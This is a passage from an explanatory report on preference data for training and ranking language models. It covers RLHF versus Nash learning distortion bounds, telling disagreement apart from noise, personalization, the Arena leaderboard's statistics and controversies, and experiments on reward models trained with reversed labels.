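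The paper puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by β, so a higher β means less noise. It compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy may be a random mix of replies. In the three-reply example, it would always send the warm reply, which beats both others.

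With unlimited data and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the bounds are:

| Error rate when one reply is worth 1 and the other 0 | β | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | At most 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | At most 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | At most 12.0 |

If each person answers only once and there are many options, no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning. RLHF's guarantee is worse than Nash learning's whenever there are three or more options, and its distortion grows at least in proportion to β when β is large.

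More noise improves the guarantees because it makes votes reflect how much people care. In the three-reply example, if people vote without mistakes, the warm reply beats the blunt one 60% of the time for any v. With β at 4.6, the warm reply wins 59% of the time if v is 0.1, but only 37% if v is 0.9.

The proof compares the logistic curve with a straight line. If the curve were straight, a reply's share of wins would rise in proportion to its lead in average utility, and the votes would identify the best reply. But the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so many small preferences can outvote a few large ones. When β is 4.6, the curve's slope in the middle is 1.15 per unit of utility, while its average slope from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 is only 0.49. Dividing 1.15 by 0.49 gives the 2.34 in the table.

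The bound for Nash learning includes this factor once, because the Nash policy at least ties with the best policy in a direct comparison. RLHF scores replies by their results against other replies, so the proof applies the factor twice, which squares the bound.

The following population comes close to the worst case for β = 4.6. About 10.5% of people value one special reply at 1 and all other replies at 0. Everyone else values the special reply at 0 and the other replies at 0.05. Every pair then splits 50/50, so we can't identify the special reply from the votes, even though its average utility is 0.105 and that of each other reply is 0.045.

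When the trained model has to stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. The reward model best fits the pairs that people compare most often, but the trained model may have to choose between two replies that people rarely compared. If the developer doesn't draw the two replies in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion may have no limit. Gölz and colleagues note that this could affect leaderboards that show new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open how RLHF performs when the replies people compare come from the original model, which is a common way to collect data.

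None of these figures estimates how much utility a real system loses. If people broadly agree, both methods may lose almost nothing, and RLHF can beat Nash learning in some populations. In the three-reply example without mistakes, if v is 0.9, RLHF picks the blunt reply, which has an average utility of 0.94, while Nash learning picks the warm one, which averages 0.6. Estimating the typical loss would require knowing how people's utilities are distributed, which can't be read from the pooled votes.

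### What data separate disagreement from noise

Researchers can't separate disagreement from noise with only one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about how utilities depend on a reply's features.

In practice, a developer needs three kinds of data:

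| Data | What they show |
|---|---|
| Different people judge the same pair | How often people conflict with each other |
| The same person judges the same pair twice | How often people conflict with themselves |
| The same person judges many different pairs | Whether their taste predicts their other choices |

Qiu and colleagues collected all three in their study of how similar replies seem. Different people's ratings of the same pairs correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. When people rated meaning again, they mostly gave the same ratings as before, so at least some of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in how they judge meaning.

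Noise alone can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. At the 20% error rate estimated from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, four people with identical preferences would fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs.

### How much of the disagreement is systematic

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that respondents disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

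| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not respondents' mistakes. But the labels identify only a possible reason for disagreement. Respondents can still split by chance over two replies that differ in length. With four respondents per pair, as in MultiPref, an error rate of about 12% would produce some disagreement on 39% of pairs even if everyone had the same taste.

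Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify pairs of replies on which people strongly disagreed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict a range of opinions scored up to 0.65, so the text of the replies contains some information about where people will disagree. The disagreement could reflect differences in taste, but noise also produces more conflicting answers when the two replies are similar in quality.

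In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who compared writing by leading models agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The paper argues that readers weighed the qualities of the writing differently, on the evidence that each reader's overall choices fitted their own judgements of particular qualities. But readers may have picked a favourite first and then judged its qualities to match.

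A stricter test is whether knowing who is choosing helps predict new choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, trained a reward model with a shared part and an adjustment for each person. They used PRISM and 200 people from Community Alignment, another dataset of choices between replies, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted 67% of new choices, while the original reward model predicted 64%. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both datasets, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to somebody else.

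The method can detect strong differences. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the method could miss weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent. The result is good evidence against large, simple differences in taste in these datasets, but it doesn't show that people want the same things.

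Eldagla and colleagues also found that a bug had inflated the results of an earlier personalization method. The software had put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected replies but not the chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen reply from the punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Pooled, group and individual estimates

Pooled estimates are the most precise because they use everyone's answers. An individual estimate isn't influenced by other people's tastes, but it uses much less data. If someone's choices are close to even, n answers to the same comparison give a standard error of about 2/√n, so if people's utility differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, a person's own answers become more accurate than the population average only after about 16 repeats. A hierarchical model combines the pooled and individual estimates.

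Few datasets have enough answers from enough people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 1,287 PRISM users, who averaged six conversations each, and 40 people who each made about 3,750 comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Results from personalized models are mixed so far, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites research in which models without personalization often did as well or better. Grouping people hasn't clearly helped either. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a pooled model for 21 workers predicted 52.1% of choices, while separate models for two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

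Accuracy is only part of the decision, because each kind of estimate also suggests a different way to decide what a system should do:

| Estimate | Argument for using it | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Everyone lives under one rule, which suits replies that affect other people | A large minority can lose badly without the developer noticing |
| Group | The developer can see which groups lose and protect them | Somebody has to choose the groups, and their members may disagree |
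| Individual | People get what they want without having to outvote anyone | It may reinforce people's existing views or give them something harmful to others |

A developer could use group estimates to train a model to do better for whichever group it serves worst. Nash learning doesn't do this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average user but not the average within each group. Training a separate model for every combination of overlapping groups quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no traits can produce 1,024 combinations.

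The case for individual estimates is strongest when a reply affects only the person who receives it. In the opening example, giving everyone their preferred reply raises average utility by 1.8 units compared with sending everyone the blunt one, and by 4 units compared with sending everyone the warm one. We don't need to compare utilities between people to conclude that this is better than sending everyone the same reply, because some people gain and nobody loses.

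Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system chooses at random between several models that together reproduce the population's preferences. This preserves variety, but the choice doesn't depend on who is asking. If 60% of people prefer a warm reply and 40% a blunt one, and the system sends each at those rates, only 52% of people get the reply they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone gets the warm one. For a question of tone, the developer may do better to let users choose in the settings.

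## Checking the estimates before they rank or train a model

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, ranks models using votes from people who enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and pick one. On November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model. The scale makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1, so

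P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

and one logistic unit of utility is about 174 points. In November 2026, Arena listed these models at the top:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks | Gemini 4 Carbon's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
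| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 | 53.4% |

The 2-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 means people would choose the higher-ranked model 50.3% of the time. Even with a 100-point gap, they would choose it only 64% of the time.

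Arena's margins of error probably treat every vote as independent. For a model that wins about half of n independent votes, the 95% margin is roughly 680/√n points, which matches Arena's ±10, ±5 and ±6 for the top three. If some people vote often and their tastes stay similar, the true margins are wider.

The ranking also depends on what people ask. In Arena's (2026) software category, the top two models were 1 point apart, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 10th to 5th, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 5th to 9th. Ties affect the ranking less. When Arena left them out, the top eight stayed in the same order, although the gap between first and tenth place grew from 29 points to 36.

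### Adjusting for style

To separate style from content, Arena adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = uA − uB + b × (difference in length) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is log-odds of 0.41, and the extra length of A's responses accounts for 0.25 of that 0.41. If their responses were equally long, A would win about 54%. When LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, introduced the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

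The adjustment assumes that the style terms measure only style, but the length term may also capture the value of useful content in longer replies. Chen, Chiang and Li extended the method to emoji and positive tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), and acknowledged that a positive tone might go with better answers. The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and returned to the unadjusted model for search.

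### Private testing and unequal sampling

In 2025, researchers who had submitted their own models to Arena argued that a handful of companies had an unfair advantage. These companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. The researchers also objected that Arena didn't sample all models equally.

Picking the best score inflates it even when all the versions are equally good. In the November table, models with about 1,200 votes have margins of around ±18 points, or a standard error of about 9. If a company tests several equally good versions on that many votes each, the best score will on average be too high by:

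| Versions tested | Average excess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points |
| 5 | 11 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| 20 | 17 points |

Testing ten versions would therefore be worth nearly as much as the 15-point gap between first and third place.

New votes correct this, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 a model tested anonymously has kept a "preliminary" label until it gets enough votes after its public release. If Arena kept 1,200 earlier votes and added 4,800 new ones, the 14-point excess would shrink to about 3.

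New votes can't correct a score if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

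The customization may have made a large difference. In sample results from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the ranking code, the customized version scored 6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 table, the public version scored 82 points below the same Gemini model, a gap that implies it would win 38% of votes between the two. However, the two sets of scores come from different votes and may be adjusted for style differently.

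Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions and withdraw them. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it always publishes the score. A company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the company that made the model, so companies that test more can learn more about what voters like.

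Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks AI models and also sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the paid service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. This doesn't show that any score is wrong, but it makes outsiders' ability to check the scores more important. Arena has released its code, some of its votes and the full history of its leaderboards.

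Arena says that it usually gives public models an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. Since July 2025, it has also given less weight to votes on models that appear often, which it says keeps the scores unbiased however it samples models. Weighting can correct for how often models are compared, but not for changes in who votes or what they ask. For example, a model that Arena retired in 2024 has no votes from 2026.

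A change in May 2026 shows how a new source of votes can bring new biases. Arena had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. These chats also contained longer and harder prompts, so including them changed what the overall score measures.

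### Removing a few votes

The 2025 paper *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* showed that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. As a rough estimate, if a model wins about half of its n votes, deleting one win lowers its score by 347/n points, which is 0.08 points for Gemini 4 Carbon. Deleting about 50 of Carbon's wins would therefore erase its 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon. Those 50 votes are just over 1% of Carbon's total and about one in 180,000 of all votes on the leaderboard.

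Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. If two models had a million votes each, a 2-point lead would be about four times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance. But deleting wins that make up 0.6% of the leader's votes would still erase the lead.

If a ranking fails this test, a small group of careless or dishonest voters could have decided the result. The ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because the test deliberately picks the most damaging votes. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also limits how many votes it counts from the most repeated prompts, a filter that was removing about 10% of all votes in July 2025. A developer using similar filters should publish the ranking with and without them.

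### Training a reward model on wrong labels

A reward model can look accurate even when many of its training labels are wrong. Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment described earlier, also made five versions of a set of 160,800 human comparisons of AI replies, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random. Wu trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

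The average reward margin, which is the score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy fell much more slowly. For the smaller model:

| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Pairs where the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

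Accuracy measures only which reply scored higher, not by how much. Suppose people choose the warm reply 90% of the time, and 16.3% of the labels flip at random. The warm reply now wins 77% of the time, so the model should still score it higher, but the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.21. A smaller margin doesn't by itself mean a worse ranking, since more noise shrinks the whole scale. But it can affect training, because if a developer keeps the same penalty for drifting from the original model, that penalty is now larger relative to the rewards.

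The changed preferences are a clearer sign of damage than the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels reversed, the model's answer went from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be harmless, because two models trained on the same clean labels can also disagree about close pairs.

Reversing labels on close pairs did more harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest margins. People do make more mistakes on close pairs, but this experiment probably exaggerates the damage because it reversed every one of those labels, while a respondent who was only guessing would get about half of them right.

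The reversed labels added to errors already in the dataset. Wu notes that the dataset's researchers agreed with its respondents only about 63% of the time, and estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong. If both groups had the same preferences and erred equally often, the formula for test–retest agreement would give an error rate of about 25%.

### Choosing the best of several replies

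Wu next tested whether the damaged reward models picked worse replies in best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked the reply it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64.

Wu scored the chosen replies with the reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing replies with that model improved the score by 0.335, while choosing with the model trained on 50% reversed labels did no better than a random pick. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of replies grew. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a rise in these scores is no evidence that the replies are getting better.

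The gold standard in this experiment was a reward model trained on labels that already contained errors. If it had learned to favor long replies, it would have scored longer picks as better. Its scores did rise slightly with length (a correlation of 0.16). Reversing half the labels removed all information about preferences, but the model still tended to rank longer replies higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). To find out whether selection helps, a developer should ask new respondents to compare the chosen reply with a random one.

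Statistical tests can detect reversed labels that accuracy misses, but Wu points out that they require either several trained models or one known to be clean. Inspecting the data by hand can be enough to find reversed labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that made the wrong reply the preferred one in nearly half of all examples. People found it by manual inspection months after the release.

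### Five checks

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new respondents | A model that has learned the tastes of a few people | Recruits who all differ from real users |
| Compare random halves of the data | Too few answers | A bias that both halves share |
| Refit the scale under each frame | An order or label that changes the ranking | A frame that never varied |
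| Remove votes and voters | A result that depends on a few of them | A bias spread across all the votes |
| Change the link function and the treatment of ties | A result that depends on the statistical model | A badly worded question |

The first check should use new pairs judged by new people who are representative of users. Suppose 70% of a developer's respondents prefer warm replies, but only half of all users do. A reward model that always favours warmth would be right 70% of the time on new pairs judged by the same respondents, but only 50% of the time on pairs judged by a representative group of new people. The developer should also keep all comparisons from the same conversation on one side of the split, so that the model can't do well by recognizing a conversation.

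The second check measures split-half reliability. The developer splits the respondents into two random halves, fits a scale to each half and correlates the two sets of utilities. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full dataset is about 2r / (1 + r), because it has twice as many answers as each half. A correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89.

High reliability doesn't rule out bias. Ai and colleagues studied where to place advertisements in chatbot replies and found a split-half reliability of 0.966 without the "Sponsored" label and 0.975 with it, but people favoured a different placement in each condition. A developer who tested only one condition would have seen nearly perfect reliability and could not have known that the preferred placement depended on the label. The researchers also split the data by conversation, so the same respondents could appear in both halves.

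Suppose real preferences and a bias towards length each contribute 1 unit of variance to the estimated utilities, and noise contributes 0.1 in each half of the data. The estimates from the two halves correlate at 2 / 2.1, or 0.95, but the estimates from the full dataset correlate with real preferences at only 0.70. Adding respondents would push the correlation between halves towards 1 but barely change the correlation with real preferences.

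### A worked report

Suppose the developer carries out the earlier plan for comparing four models. The report on models A and B might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which reply would you rather receive?" |
| Sample | 386 people, 1,158 comparisons, each on a different prompt |
| Votes | 520 for A, 408 for B, 230 ties |
| A's share without ties | 56% (95% interval 53–59%, allowing for several answers per person) |
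| A's share with ties as half a win | 55% |
| A's share by order | 61% when first, 51% when second |
| Test–retest agreement, all pairs | 68% in the same order, 62% reversed |
| Error rate | 20% |
| Range for A after correcting for errors, if coming first never hurts a reply | 52–68% |
| Random halves, split by respondent | A leads in both halves of nearly every split |
| Wins for A whose removal would put B ahead | 113, or 12% of decisive votes |
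| Normal curve instead of logistic | Same order for all four models |
| A's share with length and formatting held equal | 53% |

A developer who plans to train a reward model on these votes should also check how accurately the model predicts new respondents' votes, how strongly its scores correlate with reply length, and how often people prefer the replies it selects to random ones.

These results support the statement that people chose A's replies more often than B's. They don't establish that A would win whichever reply came first, because the 51% has a margin of error of about 5 points.
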